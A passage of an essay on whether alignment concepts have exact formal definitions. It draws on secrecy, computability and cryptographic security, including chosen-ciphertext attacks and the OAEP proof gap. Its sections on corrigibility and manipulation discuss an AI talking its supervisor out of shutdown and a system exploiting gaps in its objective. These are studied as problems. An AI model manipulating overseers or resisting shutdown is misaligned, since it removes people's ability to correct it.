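The one-time pad shows how this can happen. Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, notes that if *A* and *B* are random strings and *C* = *A* ⊕ *B*, then *C* alone reveals nothing about *A*. Let *A* be the key, *B* the radio signal and *C* the electricity use. Neither the radio signal nor the electricity use reveals anything about the key by itself, but someone who measures both can recover the key by computing *B* ⊕ *C*.

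Wentworth's condition, as he words it, can therefore hold while the radio signal helps an adversary to learn the secret. This is a mismatch of definition, though the example was meant to show a definition without one. Engineers can repair the condition simply by requiring zero mutual information between the secret and everything the adversary observes, taken together. In the three-way example, this joint quantity equals the whole length of the key, so the corrected condition rejects the device. The correction keeps mutual information as the measure and avoids the endless list of patches that zero correlation needs.

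The corrected condition cannot cover every conceivable extra observation, because for any key and any radio signal, one can imagine a third quantity that reveals the key when combined with the signal. Someone has to decide which observations the adversary will have, since this can't be derived from mathematics alone.

### Zero in a real device

The longest argument under the post began when the commenter TLW objected that engineers "fundamentally cannot" build a device with zero mutual information, and that they could not confirm it even if they did.

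To show the problem with confirming it, TLW gives the example of two independent fair coins, each flipped three times, that both land heads, heads, tails. The coins always agree, and the mutual information calculated from this sample is 0.918 bits, but the true value is zero. (The 0.918 matches the earlier figure because both come from a split of one third to two thirds.) Such errors are common because two fair coins flipped three times show positive mutual information in the sample nine times out of sixteen.

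For coins, more flips solve most of the problem, because the spurious information is roughly inversely proportional to the number of flips. TLW also claimed that, in general, no finite sample gives even an approximate answer. Suppose the device handles a new random 128-bit secret at each moment, and the leaked signal is some unknown scrambling of it. A million observations would almost certainly never include the same secret twice, so they would look the same whether the secret determined the signal completely or had no effect on it. A test based on such data could pass a device that leaks everything, which would be a mismatch of check.

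On building such a device, TLW pointed out that gravity makes any two things in the universe correlate slightly, and that other influences have no realistic chance of cancelling this effect exactly. On this view, recommending zero mutual information is like solving an impossible computing problem by assuming a machine that solves it.

Wentworth replied with the 2ε bound, which implies that a leak doesn't have to be exactly zero if it is small everywhere. Information theory supports him. If everything the adversary sees carries at most 0.0001 bits about the secret, a standard inequality implies that no method can raise the chance of guessing the secret by more than 0.6 percentage points.

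The answer in the thread on confirmation was that engineers can rely on their knowledge of the device's design instead of treating it as a sealed box. No program can decide for every other program whether it will run forever, but people still write programs that avoid infinite loops, because they know how they built them. Similarly, a designer can make two parts of a system share almost no information and prove it from the design. TLW did not accept the comparison, because people know a physical system only through a finite number of observations, and any model that fits them might be wrong about the next one.

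A further reply suggested a sufficiently thick lead wall, and said that engineers, who have some but not perfect mathematical knowledge of their hardware, should read "zero" as zero within some tolerance. The reply limited this to cases without an intelligent and resourceful adversary, which is awkward because the example involves one.

Suppose the wall weakens the radio signal until it has one millionth of the power of the background noise. If the noise is Gaussian, each independent sample then carries at most about 0.0000007 bits. At a million samples a second, that allows up to 0.7 bits a second, enough in principle to reveal a fixed 128-bit key in about three minutes. A wall that weakened the signal a million times further would extend this to more than five years. So engineers can bound the leak, provided that they bound the total over the device's life, and the bound holds however much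 computing power an adversary has and however cleverly they analyse the data. But it depends on the engineers' assumption about noise, which could be false if the adversary has a better receiver, because they may then face less noise.

### Leaks nobody modelled

Several years after the post appeared, kave, who works at Lightcone (the organisation that runs the LessWrong forum), wrote that TLW's criticism was important and that the replies had not answered it. kave had also met several people who were confused, because of the example, about how engineers could use mutual information at all.

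kave separates two ways for the design to fail. Engineers may overlook an interaction, such as vibrations that the electronics make while running, or magnetic coupling between two components that they treat as independent. Or they may know about an interaction but miss some way of exploiting it, as with the higher-order statistics. A true name can in principle remove the second kind of failure. Proving that a known signal carries no information may be hard, but it is a well-defined problem, and the engineers know what an answer would look like.

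Mutual information can help engineers look for the first kind of failure, though it does not remove it. In kave's example, engineers have sped up an adder, the circuit that adds numbers, in a way that makes its behaviour less uniform across inputs. Someone thinking in terms of mutual information would ask whether this unevenness carries information about the inputs to another part of the system, while a designer who thought only about correlation would have less reason to ask.

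kave concedes that the remaining gap may be wide enough for a human adversary to exploit, never mind a stronger one. If true names are supposed to produce systems that withstand unlimited optimization, kave thinks the strategy is "kind of sunk". The defence kave offers is more modest. At some point people have to argue that switching a system on will be all right, and there are too many considerations to examine one by one. A true name reduces them to a list of assumptions short enough to argue about. Another commenter agreed, and added that a proof from stated assumptions rules out large classes of unknown problems at once. If an assumption later turns out to be false, people at least learn where a problem was hiding.

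This defence seems right, but it gives up part of what made the example attractive. Wentworth's original claim was about an adversary who has only the leaked radio signal, and it holds for that adversary. But a real adversary wants the secret, and will search for vibrations, magnetic fields and reused keys as readily as for patterns in the data. The definition moves the optimization pressure from the analysis of the signal to the engineers' model of the device.

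### What one example can settle

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who took part in the thread, asked whether anyone should judge the prospects for escaping Goodhart's law from one example. He suggested looking at a range of cases and counting Wentworth's point as reasonable if some had effectively perfect proxies. This is fair to both sides, because a flaw in the radio example would not show that all formal definitions fail, and its success would be little evidence about definitions of "agent" or "goal". Secrecy is also an unusually favourable case, because people can state what they want from it in one sentence about guessing.

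Demski also questioned whether alignment is as demanding as keeping secrets from an adversary. He described the plan as building AI systems that share their makers' aims and use their own abilities to keep things on course, rather than containing a hostile AI. That leaves some hope that nothing will exploit every tiny flaw. TLW replied that this was mostly an objection to the example, which does resemble containing a hostile AI. Demski accepted this and admitted that Wentworth had not given an argument that researchers could achieve alignment by guessing true names.

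The distinction between an adversary and a helpful system matters because a system that shares its makers' aims has no reason to look for gaps in their definitions. But someone first has to give it those aims, and if they do so through a formal objective, the system may end up optimizing the objective instead. As in the million-option example, this requires no hostile intent.

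## Computability, a definition that held, and whether agency is like it

Computability started as a less precise idea than secrecy. Mathematicians could recognise a mechanical procedure, such as long division, long before anyone could define one exactly. The definition from the 1930s has needed no correction since, and Altair treats it as a model for what agent foundations could achieve.

### Turing's human computer

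A mechanical procedure is a finite list of explicit instructions that someone can follow without ingenuity or choice. In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, the Cambridge philosopher Peter Smith (2010) adds that the demands on the person must stay within a fixed limit, so that no step requires them to be cleverer than before. The number of steps must be finite, but it can be enormous.

Alan Turing's 1936 analysis started from a person calculating on paper, which is what "computer" meant at the time. He asked what such a person can do in a single step. They can't use infinitely many symbols, because some would look too alike to tell apart. They can take in only a limited part of the page at once, and they can't jump arbitrarily far across it without losing their place. Turing also allowed them only finitely many states of mind.

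A Turing machine keeps these limits and drops everything else about the person. It has a strip of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. For each combination of state and symbol, a finite table specifies what to write, which way to move, and which state to enter.

### Why logicians trust the definition

Logicians produced two other definitions at about the same time. In Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, every calculation consists of substituting expressions into functions. The recursive functions are those built from simple operations on whole numbers, such as adding one, by combining them, repeating them, and searching for the first number that meets a condition. The three definitions look very different, but logicians soon proved that they define the same functions. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these are all the functions a mechanical procedure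 can compute.

A narrower class of functions shows what failure would have looked like. The primitive recursive functions are those computed by programs in which every loop has a fixed number of repetitions before it starts. They include addition, multiplication and powers. Someone can list all such programs mechanically and call the functions *f*₀, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on. Now let

*g*(*n*) = *f*ₙ(*n*) + 1.

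Anyone can compute *g* by finding the *n*th program, running it on *n* and adding one. But *g* differs from every function on the list, since it differs from *f*ₙ at *n*. So "primitive recursive" leaves out a function a mechanical procedure can compute.

The same trick does not work against Turing machines, because some of them never stop. If someone lists all Turing machines and defines *g* the same way, the procedure for *g* is a machine on the list. It runs forever when given its own number as input, so there is no contradiction.

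This argument bears on whether anyone can prove that a definition fits an informal concept. In *Squeezing arguments* (2010), Peter Smith points out that the argument is an ordinary mathematical proof, found in standard textbooks, even though its conclusion is about the informal idea of a mechanical procedure. It proves that a definition does not fit, which takes only one counterexample. A counterexample to the Church–Turing thesis would be a mechanical procedure for a function that no Turing machine computes, and nobody has found one since 1936. Smith counts both the lack of a counterexample and the agreement between the definitions as support for the thesis, but not as proof.

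### Kreisel's squeeze

In the 1960s, the logician Georg Kreisel showed how to go further for a different concept, logical validity. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) reconstructs his argument. A sentence is valid in Kreisel's informal sense if it is true in every structure, whatever objects it is about and whatever its non-logical words mean. "If something is red and round, then something is red" is valid in this sense. Kreisel limited the argument to first-order logic, in which "all" and "some" apply to objects but not to their properties.

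The usual formal definition of validity is truth in every set-theoretic model, where a model is a set of objects together with meanings for the non-logical words. This might not match the informal concept, because some structures are too large to be sets. The universe of all sets is one. Conceivably, a sentence could be true in every model but false in one of these larger structures. Kreisel ruled this out as follows:

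1. If a sentence is provable from the standard rules of first-order logic, it is intuitively valid, because each rule preserves truth in any structure.
2. If a sentence is intuitively valid, it is true in all set-theoretic models, because every model is a structure.
3. If a sentence is true in all set-theoretic models, it is provable. This is Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem.
4. So the provable sentences, the intuitively valid ones and those true in all models are the same.

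The informal concept lies between two formal ones, which the theorem proves equivalent, so all three coincide. The argument doesn't require an exact definition of a structure. Dean and Kurokawa doubt that Kreisel was thinking only of structures too large to be sets, since mathematicians relied on validity long before they distinguished such structures from sets. The argument also works on their reading, as long as its first two steps are right.

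Peter Smith offers a similar argument for the Church–Turing thesis. Every recursive function is mechanically computable, because a person could follow the table of a Turing machine that computes it. For the converse, he uses a very permissive definition that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii worked out in the 1950s. The workspace can be any network of cells, and each step can rewrite and rewire a patch of it. The patch can be as large as a galaxy, provided its maximum size is fixed in advance. A procedure that broke these rules would need, for example, infinitely many symbols or unlimited attention, so it would not be mechanical.

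The last step is a theorem that even this definition yields only recursive functions. The proof encodes the whole workspace as a number, calculates how that number changes at each step, and searches for the first step at which the procedure halts. Peter Smith thinks the argument counts as a proof of the thesis, though he admits this is a minority view.

### Concepts that cannot be squeezed

A squeezing argument needs a theorem showing that the two formal concepts cover the same cases, and for most concepts no such theorem exists. For example, every man over seven feet is tall and every tall man is over five feet, but many men are between those heights, so the two bounds don't determine who is tall. Kreisel's argument also fails for second-order logic, in which "all" can apply to properties as well as objects, because no proof system proves exactly the valid sentences.

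The informal concept also has to be fairly sharp already. Peter Smith thinks the everyday idea of validity doesn't settle whether "the cup contains water" validly implies "the cup contains H₂O", or whether a contradiction implies everything. Logicians had to decide that validity depends on logical form before Kreisel's argument could start. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes point out that several kinds of mathematical structure can serve as the models, and that a squeeze is less convincing without criteria for choosing among them.

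"Computable" also had to be made more precise, because in everyday use it leaves open who or what does the computing, under which physical laws, and how quickly. Logicians settled on step-by-step work with symbols and no time limit, and Turing's definition fits that narrower concept. The squeezing argument shows that the narrower concept, though only partly precise, already has an exact boundary. This is surprising, but it does not show that everyone had meant that boundary all along.

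### Computable does not mean feasible

The definition of computability ignores how long a procedure takes, which matters a lot in practice. Trying every setting of 300 on–off switches is a mechanical procedure, but there are 2³⁰⁰ settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An engineer who used "computable" to define "feasible" would have a definition that doesn't match the concept. This isn't a flaw in the Church–Turing thesis, which was never about feasibility.

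Feasibility is usually formalized as polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. The Cobham–Edmonds thesis is the claim that this definition captures what is feasible. It is a useful rule, but the fit is much looser than it is for computability. A procedure that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of length 10, while an exponential procedure that takes 2^(*n*/1000) steps needs only 1,024 for an input of length 10,000.

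So the same field has one definition that has held up for ninety years and another that everyone knows is approximate. If researchers find a definition of "agent", it could turn out like either.

### Does agency resemble computation?

In *Agent foundations*, Altair argues that agency, like computation, does not depend on what the system is made of. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could make progress without going back to check it against the world. He doubts that Archimedes could have found computability theory, because nothing in his life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. But he thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have found it without knowing about transistors, and that researchers today have similarly ample experience with agents.

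Altair describes Turing as trying to understand computation in order to build better computers, but Turing's 1936 paper was about whether a mechanical procedure could decide which sentences of first-order logic are provable. To show that none could, he needed a definition that covered every possible procedure. This makes the comparison with agency less encouraging, because Turing knew from a specific problem what his definition had to do, and researchers on agency have not agreed on such a problem.

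The reader who criticised Altair for avoiding experiments also objected to comparing agency with computability. The critic argued that people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and that computation may be unusually easy to formalise neatly. Using it as the precedent assumes that agency is equally neat. The critic also asked how far humans and AI models behave like agents at all, which proving theorems can't settle. Another reader answered that relativity and information theory owed a great deal to thought alone, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic replied that such theories lasted because scientists went on to test them.

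Both have a point, but neither mentions that mathematicians before 1936 had centuries of clear examples of mechanical procedures and rarely disagreed about them. People do disagree about whether thermostats, companies and language models are agents, so there are fewer agreed cases against which to test a definition of agency.

Wentworth uses an example from physics to explain how one recognises the right definition. In the discussion under *Why Agent Foundations?*, he imagines someone in 1665 trying to define force. They notice that heavier objects take more force to push and that a stronger push makes things speed up faster. They already have more or less the right definition of mass, but still need one for acceleration. They could measure force by how far a spring stretches, but the main reason to trust a definition of force is that force equals mass times acceleration in experiment after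 experiment. For mathematical concepts, he expects proofs to provide most of the reason to trust a definition. He adds that known definitions guide the search for new ones, as the definition of temperature helped people find one for heat.

The example from physics is good evidence because people can measure force, mass, and acceleration separately, with a spring, a balance, and a ruler and clock, so the equation could have turned out to be false. If physicists had defined force as mass times acceleration, they would have learned nothing from the equation. Likewise, a theorem connecting formal definitions of "goal" and "world model" shows that the definitions fit each other, but it doesn't show that they fit the systems people call agents.

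*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* suggests a way to locate the disagreement. Computation has definitions at four levels: what a Turing machine can do, how problems divide into complexity classes, what is tractable in our universe, and what real chips or neurons do. The equivalence of Turing machines and lambda calculus belongs to the first level and would hold under different laws of physics. The Cobham–Edmonds thesis belongs to the third because it is a claim about our universe. We can then ask how different from ours a universe could be before a given alignment strategy stopped working.

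Altair's method makes sense if agency, like the Turing machine, can be defined without relying on facts about our world. If the definition does depend on such facts, we are unlikely to find it by thought alone. Critics still lack a principled refutation, which would list every level at which agency could be defined and show that no definition at any of those levels has enough content for proving the results alignment needs.

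### Rival definitions of a goal

Convergence was part of the evidence for the Church–Turing thesis, which raises the question of whether definitions of agency are converging too. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines several attempts to define and measure goal-directedness. Matt MacDermott and colleagues define it using only behaviour. On their definition, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it optimises for that goal. A mouse that always heads for the cheese in a maze scores highly, and one that wanders at random scores zero.

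If the maze has no cheese, every path is equally good and the definition cannot distinguish searching from wandering. Rajcic and Søgaard think technical changes could handle such cases. They see a more serious problem in deciding which goal the mouse has. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and in a maze with one piece of cheese all three goals would lead it down the same path. A definition based on behaviour in familiar conditions would likewise give intended goals the same score as the accidental ones that Wentworth worries about.

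Other researchers look for goals inside the system. To test whether this could work, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than guessing. They conclude that the networks do not encode goals directly, but the experiment does not show this. A network's weights determine everything it does, so someone who ran each network on examples from both tasks could probably tell which one it had learned. The result is better evidence that the same goal can take many internal forms and that their classifier could not recognise them.

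They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each one measures how well a system fits a particular way of modelling it. That goes further than their evidence, which covers only the measures proposed so far. But researchers have not reached agreement. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, defines agency as a balance between curiosity and empowerment. Curiosity is a drive to seek out what one predicts badly, and empowerment is the greatest mutual information that a system's actions can have with its later states. Kapelko admits that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

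These definitions give very different results for a thermostat. It would score highly on MacDermott's, because its switching is easy to predict by assuming that it wants the room at 20 degrees. It would be far from Kapelko's ideal agent, because it doesn't seek out surprises or try to widen its options. Both definitions could be good if "goal-directed" and "agent" are different concepts, but then researchers need to say which concept matters for safety.

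If independent definitions of agency turned out to be equivalent, that would be good evidence that they describe something real rather than a side effect of one formalism. But it would not show that this is the definition alignment needs. All three definitions of computability ignore time, so their equivalence doesn't show which functions can feasibly be computed. Definitions can also agree because researchers started from the same assumptions. The present disagreement doesn't prove that no good definition exists, since the word "agent" may cover several concepts, each with its own good definition.

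### Manipulation and corrigibility

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, doubts that the concepts needed for alignment have useful true names. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he focuses on manipulation. A corrigible AI should not talk its supervisor out of wanting to switch it off, but it should be able to give the supervisor useful information. Both can change what the supervisor wants, so a definition has to separate good influence from bad.

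Byrnes thinks people judge what counts as manipulation using a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies about what a button does and you press it, people trace the act to Bob's will rather than yours. They picture a will as a cause that has no causes of its own. But real decisions always have causes, and the better an AI can predict and influence a person, the less this picture will help it decide what counts as manipulation.

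Byrnes then considers possible replacements. An AI could avoid making people want anything they would not have wanted if it had done nothing, but telling someone a plain fact can change what they want. Alternatively, it could give information without caring what people end up wanting. Byrnes objects that explaining something difficult requires caring whether the listener understands, and that beliefs and desires are too closely connected to care about one and ignore the other. Abram Demski has suggested that an agent is something whose results are easier to predict than its actions. By that definition, someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips, who then pursued them cleverly, would still be an agent.

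Wentworth replied that there may be a natural definition after all. A general intelligence probably solves problems by splitting them into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could take over the others, the system would work badly, so capable AIs must have some way to stop their parts from manipulating each other. He called this argument "frustratingly non-constructive". Byrnes answered that human minds don't have such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater remembers that they plan to wear it that evening, so they don't shrink it in a hot dryer. Wentworth pointed out that people often lose sight of the larger aim.

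Even if Wentworth is right about the parts of an AI, the restraint between them might not have a simple definition. It also might not carry over to people, because a subproblem has a fixed aim, while people are often still working out what they want.

Byrnes's argument is strongest against a definition that tries to keep everything in the everyday idea of manipulation. Turing left out parts of the everyday idea of computing, and Byrnes accepts that some confused intuitions about physics correspond to rigorous concepts. A definition of manipulation could likewise leave out the uncaused will, but it is hard to know what else it can safely omit. Logicians could ignore how long a computation takes because they wanted to know what was possible in principle, but a definition of manipulation that ignored slow changes in social norms, for example, would permit one of the things Byrnes most wants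 to prevent.

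## Secure encryption, a definition revised after attacks

Cryptographers have worked since the early 1980s on what a definition of secure encryption can safely leave out, and attackers have exposed some of their mistakes. Because the one-time pad needs such long keys, nearly all practical encryption aims for less than perfect secrecy. The ciphertext may contain information about the message, provided nobody can extract it in a feasible amount of time.

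Defining secure encryption exactly took several attempts. *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) describes two that failed. One required only that attackers could not work out the secret key, but a "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged meets that requirement. The other required that attackers could not recover the whole message from the ciphertext, but a cipher that scrambles the second half of each message and leaves the first half readable meets that one. People built schemes and proved that they met definitions like these, but the schemes were later broken.

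### Semantic security

In *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali instead required that whatever an attacker can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, the attacker could also have computed without it. They called this semantic security and explained it by comparing games. In one game, a challenger picks a message at random and the attacker guesses some fact about it, such as whether it mentions money, without seeing the message or its ciphertext. If 70% of the possible messages mention money, an attacker who always answers yes is right 70% of the time. In another game, the attacker chooses which fact to guess and also sees the ciphertext. The scheme is secure if no attacker with feasible computing power does noticeably better with the ciphertext than without it.

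An equivalent requirement is easier to use in proofs. The attacker names two messages of the same length, the challenger encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker has to say which. Goldwasser and Micali proved that a scheme that passes this test is semantically secure. If ciphertexts helped an attacker guess a fact about messages, the attacker's guesses would differ for some pair of messages, and the attacker could use that difference to tell the two apart. Conversely, an attacker who can tell two messages apart can guess the message better than chance when those two are the only possibilities.

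Suppose the attacker names "sell" and "hold". The challenger tosses a coin to choose between them, encrypts the result, "hold", and the attacker guesses which message was encrypted. An attacker who ignores the ciphertext will be right in half of all such rounds. One who is right in 53% of them in the long run has an advantage of 0.53 − 0.50 = 0.03. The definition requires every efficient attacker's advantage to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the key length as keys get longer. An efficient attacker who kept an advantage of 0.03 at every key length would therefore break the scheme.

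The basic form of RSA, the best-known public-key system, fails this test. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, and the same message always gives the same ciphertext. The attacker encrypts "sell" and "hold", sees which result matches the given ciphertext, and wins every round, for an advantage of 0.5. A secure scheme must therefore use randomness, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts.

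Goldwasser and Micali's scheme does this one bit at a time. The receiver multiplies two large secret primes to get *n*, and publishes *n* and a suitable number *y* that is not a square modulo *n*. To send a 0, the sender picks a random *x* and sends the remainder when *x*² is divided by *n*. To send a 1, the sender uses *yx*² instead of *x*².

With the toy values *n* = 7 × 11 = 77 and *y* = 6, *x* = 2 encrypts a 0 as 4 and a 1 as 24, while *x* = 3 encrypts them as 9 and 54. The receiver knows that 7 divides *n*, and that the squares used here leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7. Since 24 leaves a remainder of 3, it stands for a 1. When *n* is hundreds of digits long, there is no known efficient way to recognise the squares without knowing its factors. Goldwasser and Micali proved that anyone who could tell two encrypted messages apart could also recognise the squares efficiently.

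### What a reply gives away

Goldwasser and Micali wrote that any notion of security depends on what the attacker can do. They assumed "a passive line-tapper", who reads ciphertexts and calculates. Many real attackers can also send ciphertexts of their own and see how the recipient responds.

Their scheme has no defence against this. Suppose an attacker intercepts the number 24 and multiplies it by *y* = 6, which gives 144, then divides by 77 and keeps the remainder, 67. The attacker sends 67 to the receiver, who finds that it leaves 4 on division by 7 and reads it as a 0. Multiplying by *y* always flips the bit, because *y* × *yx*² is the square of *yx*. An attacker who learns that 67 means 0 therefore knows that 24 meant 1, without factoring 77. The scheme still meets the definition of semantic security, so the definition is mismatched to any system whose receivers respond to messages from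 strangers.

The stronger definition, security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, gives the attacker a decryption service. Victor Shoup (2001), in *OAEP Reconsidered*, describes it as a game in five stages:

1. The challenger creates a public and a private key, and the attacker gets the public one.
2. The attacker submits any ciphertexts they like, and the challenger decrypts them.
3. The attacker names two messages of equal length, and the challenger encrypts one at random. The result is the target.
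4. The attacker submits more ciphertexts, which can be anything except the target.
5. The attacker guesses which message the target contains.

The advantage is again the attacker's probability of winning minus one half, and it must be negligible for every efficient attacker. An attacker who uses the trick with 24 and 67 wins this game every time.

### Bleichenbacher's attack

The new definition addressed a practical threat, even though receivers rarely decrypt messages on request. Daniel Bleichenbacher of Bell Labs showed in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* (1998) that an attacker needed much less than full decryption. PKCS #1 was a standard for arranging data in a fixed pattern before encrypting it with RSA, and SSL 3.0, the protocol that then protected web connections, used it. Servers often returned an error when a decrypted message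 lacked the pattern, so whoever sent the message could learn whether the data inside had it.

An attacker could record someone else's ciphertext and send the server a long series of altered versions, choosing each one based on earlier replies. Each reply revealed a little about the original message until only one possibility remained, so the attacker could recover the message without factoring the key. In Bleichenbacher's tests on a server he simulated, this took between 300,000 and two million queries. Hal Finney checked three real SSL servers and found that two revealed enough for the attack to work.

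RSA's notice to customers, *RSA Material on PKCS#1 Crack* (1998), listed SSL servers, but not secure email, among the products at risk. The next version of the standard introduced a different preparation step, OAEP. Bleichenbacher had recommended OAEP because its designers offered a proof that it was secure against such attacks. According to *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption* (2000), people who wanted to keep using the old version received patches.

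Cryptographers had already strengthened the definition before this attack. Shoup credits the stronger version to Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon in 1991, seven years earlier, and a weaker one to Moni Naor and Moti Yung in 1990. OAEP also came before the attack, in 1994. Engineers revised their practice after the attack. Bleichenbacher wrote that people often regarded a weakness to chosen ciphertexts as only theoretical.

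The theorists gave the hypothetical attacker complete decryptions, so their definition also covered attackers who get one bit at a time from error messages, which the theorists did not have to foresee. This is good evidence that a formal definition can protect against attacks nobody has described, provided it assumes a powerful enough attacker. But the general kind of attack had been known on paper for years. Bleichenbacher cites a 1982 report by G. I. Davida as showing that chosen ciphertexts defeat basic RSA.

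The definitions also left out some of what an attacker could observe. In the formal game, the challenger's only response to a malformed ciphertext is to reject it. In 2001, James Manger found that an implementation of RSA with OAEP could reveal more, for example through the wording of an error message or the time it took to appear, and he used this information to decrypt messages. This is better described as a mismatch between the model and the implementation, since the mathematical decryption procedure had no error messages or running time to observe.

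### A gap in the proof of OAEP

OAEP's own proof had a hole in it. To encrypt a message *m*, the sender adds a row of zeros, picks a random string *r*, and uses two hash functions *G* and *H* to calculate

*s* = *G*(*r*) ⊕ (*m* followed by zeros),  *t* = *H*(*s*) ⊕ *r*.

The ciphertext is *f*(*s*, *t*), where *f* is RSA or some other function that is hard to reverse without the private key. The receiver undoes these steps and rejects the ciphertext unless the zeros reappear. The proof uses the random oracle model, which treats *G* and *H* as perfectly random functions that everyone can consult.

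Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, who designed OAEP, argued, roughly, that someone who makes up a ciphertext without consulting *G* and *H* in the right way has almost no chance of producing the zeros. They concluded that attackers who submit ciphertexts will get either a rejection or a message they already knew, so the decryption service does not help them.

Shoup noticed that this argument overlooks the target, which the challenger made by consulting *G* and *H* on the attacker's behalf. An attacker might be able to alter the target into a valid ciphertext for a related message without following the recipe. The argument therefore works for stage 2 of the game but not for stage 4. Bellare and Rogaway had proved only the weaker property from 1990, sometimes called security against lunchtime attack, in which the attacker loses the decryption service before the target arrives.

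Shoup also showed that no standard proof could fill the gap for every *f*. He constructed a hypothetical setting containing a function that is hard to reverse but makes OAEP insecure. He then proposed a variation, OAEP+, with a complete proof.

Eiichiro Fujisaki, Tatsuaki Okamoto and colleagues (2001), in *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, repaired the original scheme by strengthening the requirement on *f* so that nobody can recover even the part *s* from *f*(*s*, *t*). They proved that OAEP then meets the stronger definition in the random oracle model. RSA meets this requirement if it is hard to reverse at all, because anyone who could recover *s* could also recover the rest. The version in industrial use had therefore been secure in that model all along, in Shoup's words "essentially by accident, rather than by design", and nobody had attacked it through the gap.

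The mismatch here was in the check. For several years, cryptographers accepted a proof that did not establish that RSA with OAEP met the definition, and during that time a standards body adopted the scheme, partly because of the proof. The definition was right, and the scheme turned out to meet it.

The repaired proof gives less assurance than it may seem to. It turns a successful attacker into a method for reversing RSA, which may have to try every pair of the attacker's queries to *G* and *H*. If the attacker makes 2⁶⁰ queries to each, the method could need 2¹²⁰ RSA calculations. Factoring a 1024-bit RSA key is usually estimated to take only about 2⁸⁰ steps, so such an attacker could exist even if that estimate is correct. Fujisaki and colleagues acknowledge that their reduction is not tight, and Shoup considered the guarantee less meaningful than the one for OAEP+ at typical key sizes.

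### The argument over "provable security"

Cases like OAEP led the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes to write "Another Look at 'Provable Security'", which they posted in 2004. The paper was contentious enough that the *Journal of Cryptology* put it in a new category of "position papers". The *Editor's Note* (2007) records that some cryptographers thought it did not belong in the journal.

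Koblitz and Menezes (2019) look back on fifteen years of such papers in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* and list four places where a security proof can go wrong. The description of the protocol may leave out a necessary step, the definition may give the attacker too little power, the assumptions may have little support, or the proof may contain a mistake or guarantee nothing at practical key sizes. They object most to the word "proof" and prefer "argument", because "proof" suggests complete certainty to outsiders and discourages them from looking further.

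One of their examples is Bluetooth pairing, in which two devices agree on a secret key by exchanging points on a curve, each with two coordinates. Both devices then display a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this was secure. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker sitting between the devices could replace the second coordinate of each point with zero. The displayed numbers still matched because they depended only on the first coordinates. About a quarter of the time, both devices ended up with a key of zero, which the attacker also knew. Lindell had treated each point as a single object and included all of it in the calculation of the six-digit number, so his proof applied to a slightly different protocol from the one Bluetooth devices used.

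Richard Lipton, a computer scientist with some sympathy for Koblitz, tells a more extreme story in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010). A colleague wanted to prove that his operating system leaked no information, and had written a formula to express this. Lipton showed him that the formula was a theorem of set theory, true of every function, so even a valid proof of it would have revealed nothing about the operating system. The colleague was not embarrassed, and said they would have to find another formula.

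Goldreich replied to Koblitz and Menezes that people wrongly blame the proofs for such cases, which are failures of definition. He thinks vague specifications are especially dangerous in cryptography because an attacker acts after the designer has finished and looks for situations the designer did not imagine. The designer's intuition is therefore of little use. People can describe damage in everyday language after it happens, but he argues that they need an exact definition of it to rule it out beforehand. He also points out that critics had dismissed unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attacks as contrived before such attacks harmed real systems.

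Goldreich accepts that proofs rest on assumptions, but thinks some assumptions are better than others. It is easier to judge whether a simple problem is hard than whether a complicated protocol is secure, so it is useful to prove that the protocol is secure if the problem is hard. He says schemes designed by intuition have failed far more often than those with clear definitions and rigorous analysis, though he gives no count.

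The defenders disagree about the random oracle model. Shoup considers a proof in the model good engineering when the alternatives are impractical. Goldreich wants to abolish the model because he sees such a proof as a sanity check, and people mistake it for evidence of real security. On his view, even the repaired proof of OAEP would give little reason to trust the scheme.

The two sides disagree less on the main point than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes say it would be wrong to reject proofs for falling short of the standards of pure mathematics. They accept that proofs force authors to be precise and rule out whole categories of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. Goldreich accepts that mistakes in rigorous work are unavoidable. Koblitz and Menezes seem right that "provably secure" misleads people who don't read the theorem, but their examples do not show that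 designers would do better without formal definitions. In the Bluetooth case, people could identify the exact discrepancy because Lindell had written down what he was proving.

Even after the chosen-ciphertext definition was settled, its versions were not all equivalent. In 2009, Mihir Bellare, Dennis Hofheinz and Eike Kiltz found that they differed in when and how they forbade the attacker from asking for the target ciphertext to be decrypted. In *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011), Koblitz and Menezes argue more generally that elegant definitions still leave out many kinds of attack.

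### When the assumption is false

All these proofs depend on some mathematical problem being hard. Goldwasser and Micali had to assume that recognising squares is hard, because nobody could prove it, and they showed only that a break of their scheme would yield a fast method for recognising squares. Such a method would break the scheme without showing any fault in the definition.

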